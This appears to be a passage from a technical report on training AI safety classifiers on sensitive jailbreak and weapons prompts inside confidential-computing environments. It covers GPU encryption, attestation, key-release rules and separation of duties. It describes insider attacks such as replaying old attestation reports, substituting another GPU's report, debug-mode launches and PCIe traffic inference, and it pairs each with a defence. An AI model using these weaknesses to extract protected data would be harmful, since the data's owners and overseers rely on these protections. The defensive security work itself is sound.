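NVIDIA says the driver also encrypts and signs the commands it sends and the small programs that run on the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of management commands were encrypted and signed, but the headers and queue positions were readable in shared memory, which was sometimes enough to guess the type of command. The host could also change the queue positions, and so might be able to repeat or skip commands. The time a transfer took gave some indication of its size, since among the 4,394 control transfers they recorded, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

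Training data takes a different path, which Gu and colleagues could not fully examine because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for programming GPUs. They saw CUDA collect the keys for the copy engines and inferred that it uses them to encrypt data sets and weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* provides some direct evidence of encryption. While 8.25 gibibytes moved from a GPU to the guest, a probe recorded 17,505 calls to a decryption routine, covering 8.44 gibibytes in total. The test covered data leaving the GPU, but training batches entering it are probably encrypted too, since it would be odd for NVIDIA to encrypt only one direction.

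In the same tests, Linux's general-purpose bounce buffer on the Blackwell machine carried only disk and network traffic, and NVIDIA's driver managed separate buffers for the GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) instead gives the general-purpose buffer as an example of where GPU traffic goes. Both kinds of buffer hold ciphertext, so the difference mostly affects people tuning or monitoring the system. The CPU encrypts data for the GPU's buffers in software, which accounts for part of the slowdown in confidential mode.

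An administrator watching PCIe would see about 16 gigabytes enter the GPU at the start, which reveals the size of the model. Small transfers then follow at regular intervals, at least one per training step, and a larger one goes in the other direction whenever the program saves a checkpoint. The size of a batch can also reveal something about its contents. If the program pads each example only to the length of the longest one in the batch, an unusually long example makes the whole transfer bigger. Padding every example to 512 tokens (words or word fragments) prevents this. At eight bytes per token, a batch of 32 is then always 131 kilobytes.

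### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

In the GPUs that developers normally use for training, data and weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, as Gu and colleagues and Verma and Drean say. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that they stay encrypted there, which is incorrect for these GPUs.

The H100, H200, B200 and B300 use high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU chip. NVIDIA treats the whole package as trusted. Access controls keep the host out of the protected region, and the GPU computes on unencrypted data at full speed. To read the data directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues note that this would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not claim that its design prevents such an attack.

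According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts transactions between the GPU and its external memory. This card's memory chips are outside the GPU's package, where someone could tap the connections more easily. Whether GPU memory is encrypted therefore depends on where the memory is, and a developer should check the documents for the exact model.

The batch and the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, so the GPU has to erase them before anyone else uses it. Gu and colleagues describe how SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

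### Between GPUs in one server

In the simplest form of multi-GPU training, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Gradients can reveal information about the examples that produced them, so the gradients sent between GPUs also need protection.

Accounts conflict on whether Hopper GPUs encrypt the data they send to each other. Guo and colleagues write that they do. NVIDIA had discussed such a design, but it says that Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode it released for Hopper, leaves out NVLink encryption to improve performance. The mode still encrypts PCIe traffic. It protects data moving between GPUs by placing all eight, and the four switches that connect them, in a single confidential virtual machine.

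How much this matters depends on whether the insider can physically reach the server. An administrator who works remotely has no obvious way to read signals that pass between chips on a circuit board. A technician who can open the server might be able to. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who can intercept traffic at the switches or along the links could read or alter it. A locked server room therefore adds more protection to a Hopper machine than to a Blackwell one.

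Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. This reduces bandwidth somewhat and rules out multicast, in which a switch copies a message to many GPUs at once, so training software that relies on multicast needs another method. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the company's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends a single protected domain across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Many safety models can train on one GPU, so they don't need protected links between GPUs. With LoRA, an 8-billion-weight model needs 16 gigabytes for its frozen weights and comparatively little for the trained ones, so it should fit on an H100 with 80 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning with AdamW usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of each step. This is too much for an H100 but could fit on a B200, which has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory in confidential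 mode. A developer with Hopper machines can therefore often avoid the unencrypted links by using LoRA on a single GPU.

### Between servers

Large training clusters usually rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which saves time by letting a network card read and write GPU memory directly, without passing the data through the CPU. Confidential mode blocks this feature because the network card is an ordinary device under the host's control, and direct access would let it read unencrypted gradients or overwrite weights.

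*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that the data has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU. A straightforward setup encrypts and decrypts the data three times along the way. The first GPU encrypts the gradients for its guest, which decrypts them and encrypts them again for the network. The second guest decrypts them and encrypts them again for its own GPU, which decrypts them. The paper doesn't measure how much this slows training.

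The best response is to keep the run on one server, which is realistic for most safety models. If a developer needs several servers, LoRA helps too, because the servers exchange gradients only for the adapter. At rank 8, each exchange is about 42 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for full fine-tuning.

### What TDISP would change

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for bringing a device inside a confidential virtual machine's boundary. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Gu and colleagues describe how they work:

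1. The host starts the process by contacting a security component inside the device.
2. A trusted component on the CPU side verifies the device's identity and firmware, and passes the evidence to the guest.
3. If the guest accepts the device, hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic between them.
4. The CPU then lets that device, and no other, read and write the guest's private memory.

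The GPU could then fetch the batch directly from private memory, without the bounce buffer or its software encryption. If the network card also supported TDISP, GPUDirect RDMA could work again inside the protected boundary.

This would enlarge the trusted computing base again, because the guest would have to trust the network card's firmware. Either the card or the GPU would also have to encrypt the data before it left the server, since TDISP protects the connection to a device but not data on a cable between two machines.

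Software support for TDISP lags behind the hardware. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this direct protected access when the host also supports it. But Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, report that both Hopper and Blackwell still moved encrypted data only through bounce buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. In June 2026, the Blackwell benchmarking paper reported that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on its system, which used driver version 595. Verma and Drean were also waiting for wider software support that month. A developer planning a run now should assume that it will use bounce buffers unless a supplier can show direct access working with the full combination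 of GPU, host and software.

### Accelerators without their own protection

Some AI chips have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching such a chip to a TEE on the CPU, so that the chip becomes an extension of that environment. They call this bridging and describe two ways to do it.

One approach uses features of the CPU or hypervisor so that only the TEE can reach the accelerator. The system might reserve certain CPU cores for the TEE and let only those cores communicate with the accelerator. It could also set up one-way areas of memory. The TEE would write inputs to an area that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator would write its results to an area that only the TEE can read.

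The second way treats a whole virtual machine as the TEE and assigns the accelerator to it. This needs less special engineering, but it adds the guest's operating system and services to the trusted computing base.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that bridging "is not airtight". Data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator, so someone who taps the connection can read it. The accelerator also needs encrypted memory and internal isolation, and the operator has to turn off its debugging and monitoring features. A chip with no security features of its own may not be able to meet these conditions.

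Bridging was designed for finished models and does not cover training or the links between accelerators. A bridged training run would expose the labelled examples on their way into the accelerator and the new weights on their way out. Bridging also depends on whatever enforces the access rules. If that is an ordinary hypervisor, the administrator who controls it can presumably change the rules.

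## How a training job proves what it is and receives its keys

CPU and GPU isolation helps only if it is switched on and the right program is running inside it. The training data therefore stays encrypted until the guest has proved both through attestation. A verifier checks the guest's evidence, and the key service that stores the data key releases it if the verifier's result satisfies a set of rules.

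### What the hardware measures at launch

When a confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes its initial contents to produce a measurement. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues note in *They don't care about this* (2026) that AMD SEV-SNP reports a single measurement, whereas Intel TDX has five measurement registers. Four of the five can change while the virtual machine runs, so the guest can use them to record software it loads after launch. Each addition changes a register's value from R to H(R ‖ h), where h is the hash of the new software, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add entries to this record but can't remove one, because removal would require finding an input that hashes back to the earlier value.

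A measurement is useful only for the software it covers. Guo and colleagues point out that in an ordinary setup the hardware measures only the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Manifold Labs describes a broader measurement that covers the firmware, the kernel and the first files the kernel loads. It still excludes the programs on the encrypted disk, so anyone who held the disk key could presumably replace the training program without changing the measurement.

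Confidential containers close this gap. The hardware measures the policy that lists the permitted container images, and the guest runs only those images. The policy also fixes the commands and settings for each container, because the same training program might be safe with one setting and write its examples to a log with another.

Guo and colleagues also put the root hash of the data set into the policy. This would slow the retraining of a safety model, because people would have to approve a new measurement for every new data set, and developers may want to retrain a classifier whenever someone reports a new jailbreak. Leaving the hash out makes retraining quicker but lets an insider swap the data unnoticed.

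### The two signed reports

The key service first sends the guest a nonce, a random value used only once. The guest passes the nonce to the CPU and the GPU, and each returns a signed report that contains the nonce or a hash of it.

On an Intel machine, the guest first gets an unsigned report from the TDX module. It sends this to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that runs on the host but inside its own TEE. The enclave signs the report with an attestation key to produce a quote, and a chain of certificates connects that key to Intel. The host relays the quote but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

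NVIDIA burns a secret into each GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key it signs with, so different firmware produces a different key. Five certificates connect the key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier must already trust this root certificate and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The verifier also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been withdrawn. NVIDIA's answer includes a nonce too, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, so nobody can reuse an answer from before a withdrawal.

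The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier downloads signed lists of correct values for that driver and firmware version, and compares them with the records. If everything matches, the guest can switch the GPU into its ready state.

### How the two reports are tied together

Valid CPU and GPU reports don't prove that the two chips belong to the same machine. If a verifier checks the reports separately, an insider could submit a CPU report from one server and a GPU report from another. The virtual machine that receives the key might then be attached to a GPU with confidential mode off, whose memory the host can read. NVIDIA's reports alone don't prevent this. The press article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that they don't identify the virtual machine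 the GPU is serving, and describes an attack that used a valid report from a different GPU.

The usual solution is to put the GPU's report inside the CPU's. Manifold Labs does this with a field in the TDX quote that the guest can fill with its own data. The field is only 64 bytes long, so in practice it has to hold a hash. A guest could fill it with

d = H(n ‖ pk ‖ H(G))

where n is the nonce, pk is a temporary public key that the guest has just created, and G is the report from the GPU, or from all the GPUs if there are several. The GPU must sign before the CPU does, because the CPU's report includes the hash of G. The verifier receives n, pk and G alongside the quote and recalculates d. If anyone has substituted another GPU's report, the values no longer match.

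This works only if approved software filled in the field, which the verifier can check using the CPU's measurement. That software should also confirm that the GPU at the other end of its encrypted connection is the one that signed the report. Otherwise, even approved software could include a report that the host fetched from another GPU.

The public key, pk, protects against a relay, in which an attacker forwards the key service's request to a genuine machine and returns that machine's fresh report. If the key service encrypts the data key with pk, only the machine that created pk can decrypt it, so the attacker can't read it. A nonce doesn't stop a relay, because the report is new. *PRA-TLS* (2026) deals with a related case, in which one program on a machine produces the evidence for another. Both programs derive a secret key from the hardware they run on. If the evidence came from a different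 machine, the keys differ and the program that requested the evidence can't decrypt the nonce.

For training across several servers, Guo and colleagues put each server's report into the certificate the server uses to open encrypted connections. The servers check one another's reports as they connect, so an unapproved machine can't join the run and collect gradients.

### Who checks the reports

The verifier may be a program run by the developer or an outside service. Intel (2026) documents a service that checks the TDX quote, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and combines the results in one signed token. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for a typical server. Intel recommends checking the TDX quote and the GPU evidence together rather than the GPU evidence alone, because a confidential GPU depends on the virtual machine to manage its data. *C8s* (2026), a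 design for running confidential virtual machines on a cluster, likewise treats the CPU as the starting point for trust and verifies the GPU's evidence alongside it.

A developer that uses outside services may be unable to start a run, even on its own machines, when one of those services is down. If NVIDIA's service doesn't respond, Intel issues no token, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. Intel offers a local verifier for the GPU evidence, but the verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

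A token's summary isn't always enough to justify releasing a key. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common format for these tokens. They include a field that shows whether all the parts are tied together, and expect a key service to release secrets only if every part passes. In their sample token, the overall status is "affirming", but a field further down gives the Intel platform's firmware status as "OutOfDate" and lists two security advisories. The token is only an example, but a key service that checked only the summary would have released the key.

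Their format also assumes that GPUs don't share secrets over direct links such as NVLink. Training on several GPUs normally breaks this assumption, but a safety model that fits on one GPU avoids the problem.

### A worked release rule

Suppose that a developer is training a classifier with version 14 of its training image, the package of software that the guest runs. It has named three approvers: an engineer on the safety team, a security engineer and an internal auditor. The key service applies this rule:

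Release = S ∧ M ∧ F ∧ D ∧ N ∧ A

The symbol ∧ means "and", so every condition has to be true:

- **S (signatures):** both reports have valid signatures and certificates, and the CPU's report includes the hash of the GPU's.
- **M (measurement):** the measurement is on the current approved list.
- **F (firmware):** the CPU's and GPU's firmware versions are no older than the minimum the developer has set.
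- **D (debugging):** debugging is off on both.
- **N (nonce):** the report is tied to the nonce that the key service issued for this request, and the nonce has neither expired nor been used.
- **A (approval):** a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2, where each term is 1 if that approver has signed this measurement and 0 otherwise.

Seven requests then have these results:

| Request | S | M | F | D | N | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
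| Version 14, started normally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Key released |
| Version 13, since withdrawn | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Version 14, in debug mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Version 14, yesterday's report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Refused |
| Version 14, on old firmware | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
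| Version 14, with another server's GPU report | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Version 15, with one approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Refused |

Version 13 is a stale image. Suppose the developer withdrew it after finding that it wrote some examples to an unencrypted log. Two approvers had already signed it, and their signatures are still mathematically valid, so the image still meets the approval condition. Removing its measurement from the list stops anyone from running it again.

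The list and the approvals serve different purposes. The list lets one person remove a version in an emergency. This is safe because adding a version has no effect without two signatures. In the last row, an administrator has added version 15 to the list after only one approver signed it, so the key service does not release the keys.

"Debug build" can mean two things. An engineer can add a remote login or extra logging to the training image, which changes its measurement and makes M false. Someone can also launch the unmodified version 14 in the hardware's debug mode, which lets the host read the guest's private memory, as Kostal and colleagues explain. In that case the measurement is correct and the approvals are valid, so only D prevents it.

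The key service checks the nonce in each report so that an attacker cannot replay an old one. An old report can be genuine, signed when the machine was in good order, but accepting it would make the key service encrypt the data key with the old public key. Most attackers could not decrypt the result, but one who had since broken into that virtual machine and copied its private key could.

The rule doesn't establish where the machine is. An insider could buy a genuine server, run version 14 on it at home and satisfy all six conditions, then take their time attacking the hardware. Manifold Labs makes this harder by tying each virtual machine to the network address from which it first attested. A developer that owns its servers can do better by adding a list of permitted machines, since TDX evidence can include an identifier for the physical platform. Even that list fails if someone extracts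 a chip's signing key and forges the report.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a single step at startup. Manifold Labs repeats it about every 72 minutes. During a training run that lasts days, repeated attestation can reveal that a machine is no longer in an approved state. The key service can then withhold further keys, but it can't take back a key that the guest already has in memory.

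### EnclaveX

*EnclaveX* presents a working system, running on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H200, that attests the CPU, the GPU and the application before it releases any keys. The main threat it addresses is an administrator of Kubernetes, the software many companies use to assign programs to machines in a cluster. On a standard setup, this administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. The hardware doesn't prevent this, because the command goes through software that the guest runs. If the key service had given the data key to the virtual machine as a whole, the administrator could read the key.

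EnclaveX instead gives the keys to one application inside the virtual machine:

1. The user writes a policy listing the permitted measurements, checks the attestation of the key service, which runs in its own TEE, and uploads the policy.
2. As the virtual machine boots, the hardware measures its firmware, which in turn measures the guest operating system. The guest's kernel includes a module that EnclaveX adds for attestation.
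3. This module asks the GPU driver to attest the GPU, and the guest sends both reports to the key service.
4. If the reports satisfy the policy, the key service gives the module a signing key and marks that virtual machine as attested. This prevents anyone from starting a second copy under the same identity.
5. The module hashes the training or inference program and signs the result.
6. The key service compares the hash with the policy and sends the program its decryption keys.

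Over 100 trials, attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application step added about 0.015 seconds. These times exclude network delays because the verifier ran on the same host as the virtual machine, but even a delay of several seconds wouldn't matter to a training run that lasts hours.

The tests are much weaker evidence of security. The machine was a pre-production model with a different Intel root key, so the verifier skipped the check on Intel's quote. It also skipped any GPU measurements it didn't recognise. For the application test, the researchers installed the module's signing key by hand, but in normal use the key service would supply it after attestation. They therefore timed most of the parts but didn't demonstrate the complete chain of checks required to release a key.

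EnclaveX also relies heavily on the guest's kernel to keep the administrator away from the application. The application's memory isn't separately encrypted inside the virtual machine, so EnclaveX disables the kernel features that would let an administrator copy that memory. The benchmarks don't include an attempt to bypass this restriction. They measure inference with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The design also covers training, but the paper gives no training results. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Scontain, the company behind the SCONE software on which EnclaveX is built.

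A developer could still use the design for a safety classifier, but should probably remove the administrator's access to the guest. The policy would then be the obvious target for an attacker. EnclaveX leaves the policy to "the user", who in a small organisation may also be the Kubernetes administrator.

### When the same people control every step

If one team of administrators writes the training code, runs the verifier and manages the keys, attestation does not protect the data from that team. A member could add a line that copies the examples to a public folder, then approve the resulting image. Every signature would be genuine, so the key service would release the key.

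The remedy is separation of duties, so that no one person holds all the powers needed to steal the data. Engineers who write the training program shouldn't be able to approve it alone, and host administrators should have no role in approvals or key management.

*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) presents PALÆMON, a key service designed for this problem. A developer appoints n people and assumes that at most f of them are dishonest or careless. If every change needs f + 1 approvals, at least one approver is trustworthy. With three approvers, of whom at most one is bad, this gives the two-out-of-three rule. The two good approvers can also make a change without the bad one's agreement. The protection fails if two of the three collude.

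PALÆMON requires these approvals to create, read, change or delete a policy. Without them, an insider who couldn't satisfy the release rule could delete a condition from it. PALÆMON also allows some members a veto. With a veto, the security engineer could block a version they considered unsafe even if the other two approved it, but an absent or hostile engineer could also block an urgent retraining.

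The key service needs protection from its own administrators too. PALÆMON therefore runs in its own TEE, so clients can attest it before they trust it. A program called a certificate authority certifies genuine copies of PALÆMON, and its code contains the list of acceptable versions. Changing the list changes the authority's measurement, so an administrator can't add a modified key service unnoticed.

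Several weaknesses remain outside the key service:

- An administrator of the company's login system may be able to reset two approvers' accounts and sign as both of them. Gregor and colleagues suggest two-factor authentication with a biometric check for approvers. Signing keys on separate hardware tokens would also help, provided the same administrator can't issue replacements.
- Whoever first encrypts the data may keep a copy of the key, or of the data. The safest arrangement is to create the key inside the key service's TEE and encrypt the data in another attested program.
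- An honest approver can miss harmful code, and will almost certainly do so if the review consists of clicking a button.

A team of five may be too small for independent roles, since its members cover for one another and often share passwords. It could use approvers from other departments, but they would need to understand what they are signing.

### Linking a measurement to source code

An approver who has read the source code can't tell from a 48-byte hash whether the image was built from that code. The engineer who built the image might have added something after the review. With a reproducible build, the same source produces the same image, bit for bit, so the approver can build it independently and check whether its measurement matches the hash.

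In practice, few developers of TEE software manage this. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 deployments and reproduced only 10, three of them with information that wasn't public. Of the 12 developers they interviewed, 10 didn't prioritise or consider reproducibility. Common causes of failure include timestamps, the location of the build folder, and the order in which the computer read the files. Some projects had also put secrets into the image, so outsiders couldn't rebuild it.

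The headline figure probably overstates the difficulty for a single organisation. In 88 cases, the project didn't publish both its source and a reference build or measurement. Approvers inside the company would have both. Wilde and colleagues reproduced 10 of the remaining 27, or 37 per cent. That is still poor, but a developer that controls its own build system can fix differences in timestamps and file order.

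A training image usually includes NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which an approver can't rebuild and can only check against a known hash. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that rebuilding requires the complete set of build tools and about as much computing power as the original build. This is manageable for a training image because the approver rebuilds only the program and doesn't have to repeat the training.

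Reproducing a build also doesn't prove that the build tools are safe, because everyone who uses the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised image. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes efforts to reduce this risk by comparing compilers or building them up from very small, readable programs, but notes that trustworthy tools are hard to obtain.

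An attestable build avoids the need for identical results by running the build itself in a TEE. In the version that *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes, the hardware signs a report on

d = (h_S, h_C, m_B)

where h_S is the hash of the source code, h_C is the hash of the build settings and m_B is the measurement of the finished image. An approver can read the source, calculate its hash and check that it matches h_S. The signed report then connects that source to the measurement on the approved list, with no second build.

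*Kettle* (2026) explains that this makes checking easier by putting more trust in the hardware. The approver also has to know the correct measurement of the build system, which creates the same problem one step earlier. One suggested solution is to make the build system's first image reproducible. If a developer uses the same type of TEE for building and training, a single flaw in it could undermine both.

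### Logs and outside verifiers

A log of approved versions lets other people see what the approvers have allowed. Each entry can record the measurement, the source hash, the approvers' signatures and the date. The key service can refuse any measurement that isn't in the log, so an insider would have to leave a record before running a harmful image. Wilde and colleagues mention one such proposal, the Code Transparency Service, which aims to hold developers accountable for the programs they release.

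The log has to be hard to rewrite. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, changing an old entry changes all the later hashes. This helps only if someone outside the administrators' control keeps a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise the administrators could rebuild the whole log. The log also can't prevent the first theft, because a suspicious version may already have copied the data by the time an auditor notices it.

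An internal log can link to the source code and the reasons for each approval, but the company controls who sees it. A public log is harder to alter unnoticed, and it can be limited to hashes to keep the training code private. It would still show when the company changes its training program, and attackers might infer that a new classifier is coming. For most safety models, an internal log with copies held by another department or an outside auditor seems a reasonable compromise.

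Intel and NVIDIA can confirm that the chips are genuine and the firmware matches their records, but they cannot tell whether version 14 copies examples to a public folder. An auditor who reads the source might be able to tell. Under PALÆMON, an organisation that validates software can sit on the board that approves policies, so the developer could give an auditor one of the three votes. *Attestable Audit* protects the code further by letting an outside verifier check properties of a private program without receiving the source or the finished image.

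An outside auditor can restrain insiders only if it has some power over the key. If it only sends a report to the team that runs the key service, that team can ignore the report. A required signature or a veto lets the auditor block the key's release, provided that the people being audited can't change the rule themselves. The auditor then has to be available when the developer needs to fix a classifier quickly, and a developer that pays the auditor may still have some influence over its decision.

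## Training a safety classifier inside the environment, step by step

In this hypothetical run, a developer fully fine-tunes a classifier with 8 billion parameters (weights) on sensitive prompts, many of them about weapons. The developer has 50,000 labelled prompts for training (about 100 megabytes of text) and another 5,000 for testing, and starts from a model that anyone can download. The developer owns the server and trains in a confidential virtual machine (the guest) with one NVIDIA B200 attached. The cluster's administrators control the host but have no say in approvals or keys.

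Something leaves the protected environment at almost every step, so the developer has to decide in advance who may read it:

| Step | What leaves the environment | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the data set | Encrypted files | Approved guests; the host sees only their number and size |
| Labelling and cleaning | Single prompts, on a screen | Named annotators and reviewers |
| Approving the code | No training data | Approvers read the source code and its measurement |
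| Launch | Attestation reports and a temporary public key | The key service and the host |
| Training loop | A few averages every 100 steps; error codes | Training engineers |
| Checkpoints | Encrypted files of 96 GB | Approved training guests |
| Evaluation | Error rates; some of the misjudged prompts | Engineers see the rates, reviewers see the prompts |
| Export | Encrypted weights of 16 GB | Approved serving guests |

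### Sealing the data set

The prompts start out as unencrypted text in places such as a bug bounty inbox or the logs of an earlier classifier. A collection program, running in its own TEE, gathers them and encrypts each file with a new data key. The key service then wraps (encrypts) that data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The encrypted files can be stored on ordinary disks.

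The developer also has to delete the originals, including backups and any exported spreadsheets. This may be the hardest part of the step, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. The bug bounty team may also have a good reason to keep its reports. A realistic aim is a short list of remaining copies, with someone responsible for each.

The collection program also hashes the data set so later programs can check whether anyone has changed it. It should hash the encrypted files rather than the text, because a colleague who could see a plain hash of each prompt could hash a jailbreak they already knew and find out whether the developer had it.

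### Labelling and cleaning

People have to read prompts to label them, but no one person has to read them all. A viewing program inside the TEE can show an annotator one prompt at a time, take back a label, and offer no search or download. An annotator who labels a thousand prompts has seen 2 per cent of the set. They could still photograph the screen, but this is far slower than copying a 100-megabyte file.

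The developer can do some of the cleaning without anyone reading the data. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. Its weights are public, so the developer can run a copy inside the TEE before annotators see the text. Masking can remove useful evidence, though. In a request to track down a stranger, the address may be what makes the prompt dangerous, so a placeholder such as "ADDRESS 1" is better than a blank.

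The developer should also remove near-duplicates, or at least keep each group of them together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, near-copies of training prompts in the test set can inflate the classifier's score. OpenAI (2026) covers both data handling and deduplication in its model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, a field where very few people are allowed to look at the training data.

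Mislabelled examples are harder to deal with. An engineer would normally find them by scrolling through the data, but here a program has to pick out the suspects. One common method is to split the training set into five parts and train five trial models, each on a different four. Every prompt then gets a score from the one model that didn't train on it:

sᵢ = −ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ is its current label, and p is the probability the model gives to that label. A label with a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.1, and one with a probability of 2 per cent scores 3.9. The program shows the 500 highest-scoring prompts to two reviewers, who correct any wrong labels. The trial models can use LoRA to save computation.

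This works much better on careless mistakes than on sabotage. If an insider relabels all 300 prompts about one toxin as safe, every trial model learns the wrong label and the scores stay low. Reviewing a random sample is more likely to expose the change. If 300 of 50,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 500 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰). The reviewers would read only one per cent of the data, but they would need enough expertise to see that a technical question about a toxin was dangerous.

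### Approving the code and starting the guest

The approvers read the training program's source code and don't need to see any real prompts. They should concentrate on the places where the program writes to a disk, a log or the network. Engineers can test the program on invented prompts beforehand.

Putting the data set's hash in the measured policy slows retraining, and leaving it out lets an insider swap the data. The developer can avoid both problems by building into the image the public keys of the people responsible for the labels. The program rejects any data set they haven't signed, so new data needs their signatures but not a new image. An old data set would still carry a valid signature, so the signed record also needs a version number, which the program compares with the minimum set by the key service.

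At launch, the guest gets the data keys under the release rule described earlier, then loads the starting model. This model is public and needs no encryption, but the guest must check its hash because an administrator could otherwise substitute a version with a blind spot. Finally, the guest reads the whole data set into private memory, so the host can't see the order of the batches.

### Fitting the run on one GPU

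Most training programs use mixed precision. They do the bulk of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers for speed, but keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that rounding doesn't wipe out small updates. With the AdamW optimiser, the memory adds up as follows:

| In GPU memory | Bytes per weight | Total for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
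| Master weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Average of past gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Average of their squares, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| **Total** | **16** | **128 GB** |

This leaves 55 of the B200's 183 usable gigabytes, mostly for activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps until it has computed the gradients.

Whether the activations fit depends on how the program handles them. A model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 numbers for every token. Keeping all the intermediate results takes very roughly 5 megabytes per token. A batch of 32 prompts, padded to 512 tokens each, has 16,384 tokens and would need about 80 gigabytes, which is too much. Processing eight prompts at a time and adding up their gradients would reduce this to 20 gigabytes. The program could also keep only the input to each layer and recompute the rest when needed.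 The inputs take 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 262 kilobytes, per token. The full batch would then need 4.3 gigabytes for the inputs, plus about 3 gigabytes for the layer being recomputed. Recomputing increases the total computation by roughly a third.

The run therefore fits on one B200 with room to spare, and no gradients have to travel between GPUs. Several changes would alter this:

- **A larger model.** At 16 bytes per weight, 11.4 billion weights would fill the GPU before it had stored any activations.
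- **Reinforcement learning.** A value model and a frozen reference model of the same size would raise the total to 128 + 128 + 16 = 272 gigabytes, if the program trained all of the value model's weights.
- **Long inputs without recomputation.** One agent transcript of 32,768 tokens would need over 160 gigabytes for activations. With recomputation, it would need about 14.
- **An older GPU.** The 128 gigabytes won't fit on an 80-gigabyte H100.

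In those cases, the developer could spread the run over several B200s in one protected server.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) assumes instead that modern large models won't fit on a single machine, let alone inside its TEE. Its system, AFTUNE, runs fine-tuning on ordinary accelerators at full speed and records cryptographic commitments, which fix what the program computed so that nobody can change the record later. A TEE on a CPU then checks the work by recomputing parts of it. This could show that a provider carried out the agreed training, but the prompts would be readable on the accelerators throughout, so AFTUNE would better suit a developer who worries more about sabotage than theft.

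### The training loop and its logs

With 32 prompts per batch, one pass through the training set takes 1,563 steps, and three passes take 4,689. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for a B200, the run would take about 80 minutes, not counting any slowdown from confidential mode.

During training, the prompts, gradients and weights stay in the guest and the GPU. Engineers need to know whether training is working, so every 100 steps the program logs five numbers: the step, the average error, the size of the gradient, the speed and the memory in use. At eight bytes per number, the logs for the run come to less than two kilobytes. Each average covers 3,200 prompts, so it reveals very little about any one of them. The format of the logs matters as much as their size, because a free-text field could contain a prompt, either by mistake or on purpose.

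OpenAI similarly restricts what its staff see in Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across a business customer's related requests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, without the prompts or responses, unless the customer shares more. Although this system monitors finished models, engineers on a confidential training run would be in much the same position as OpenAI's staff, knowing that something had gone wrong but having little information about the cause.

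### Debugging without open logs

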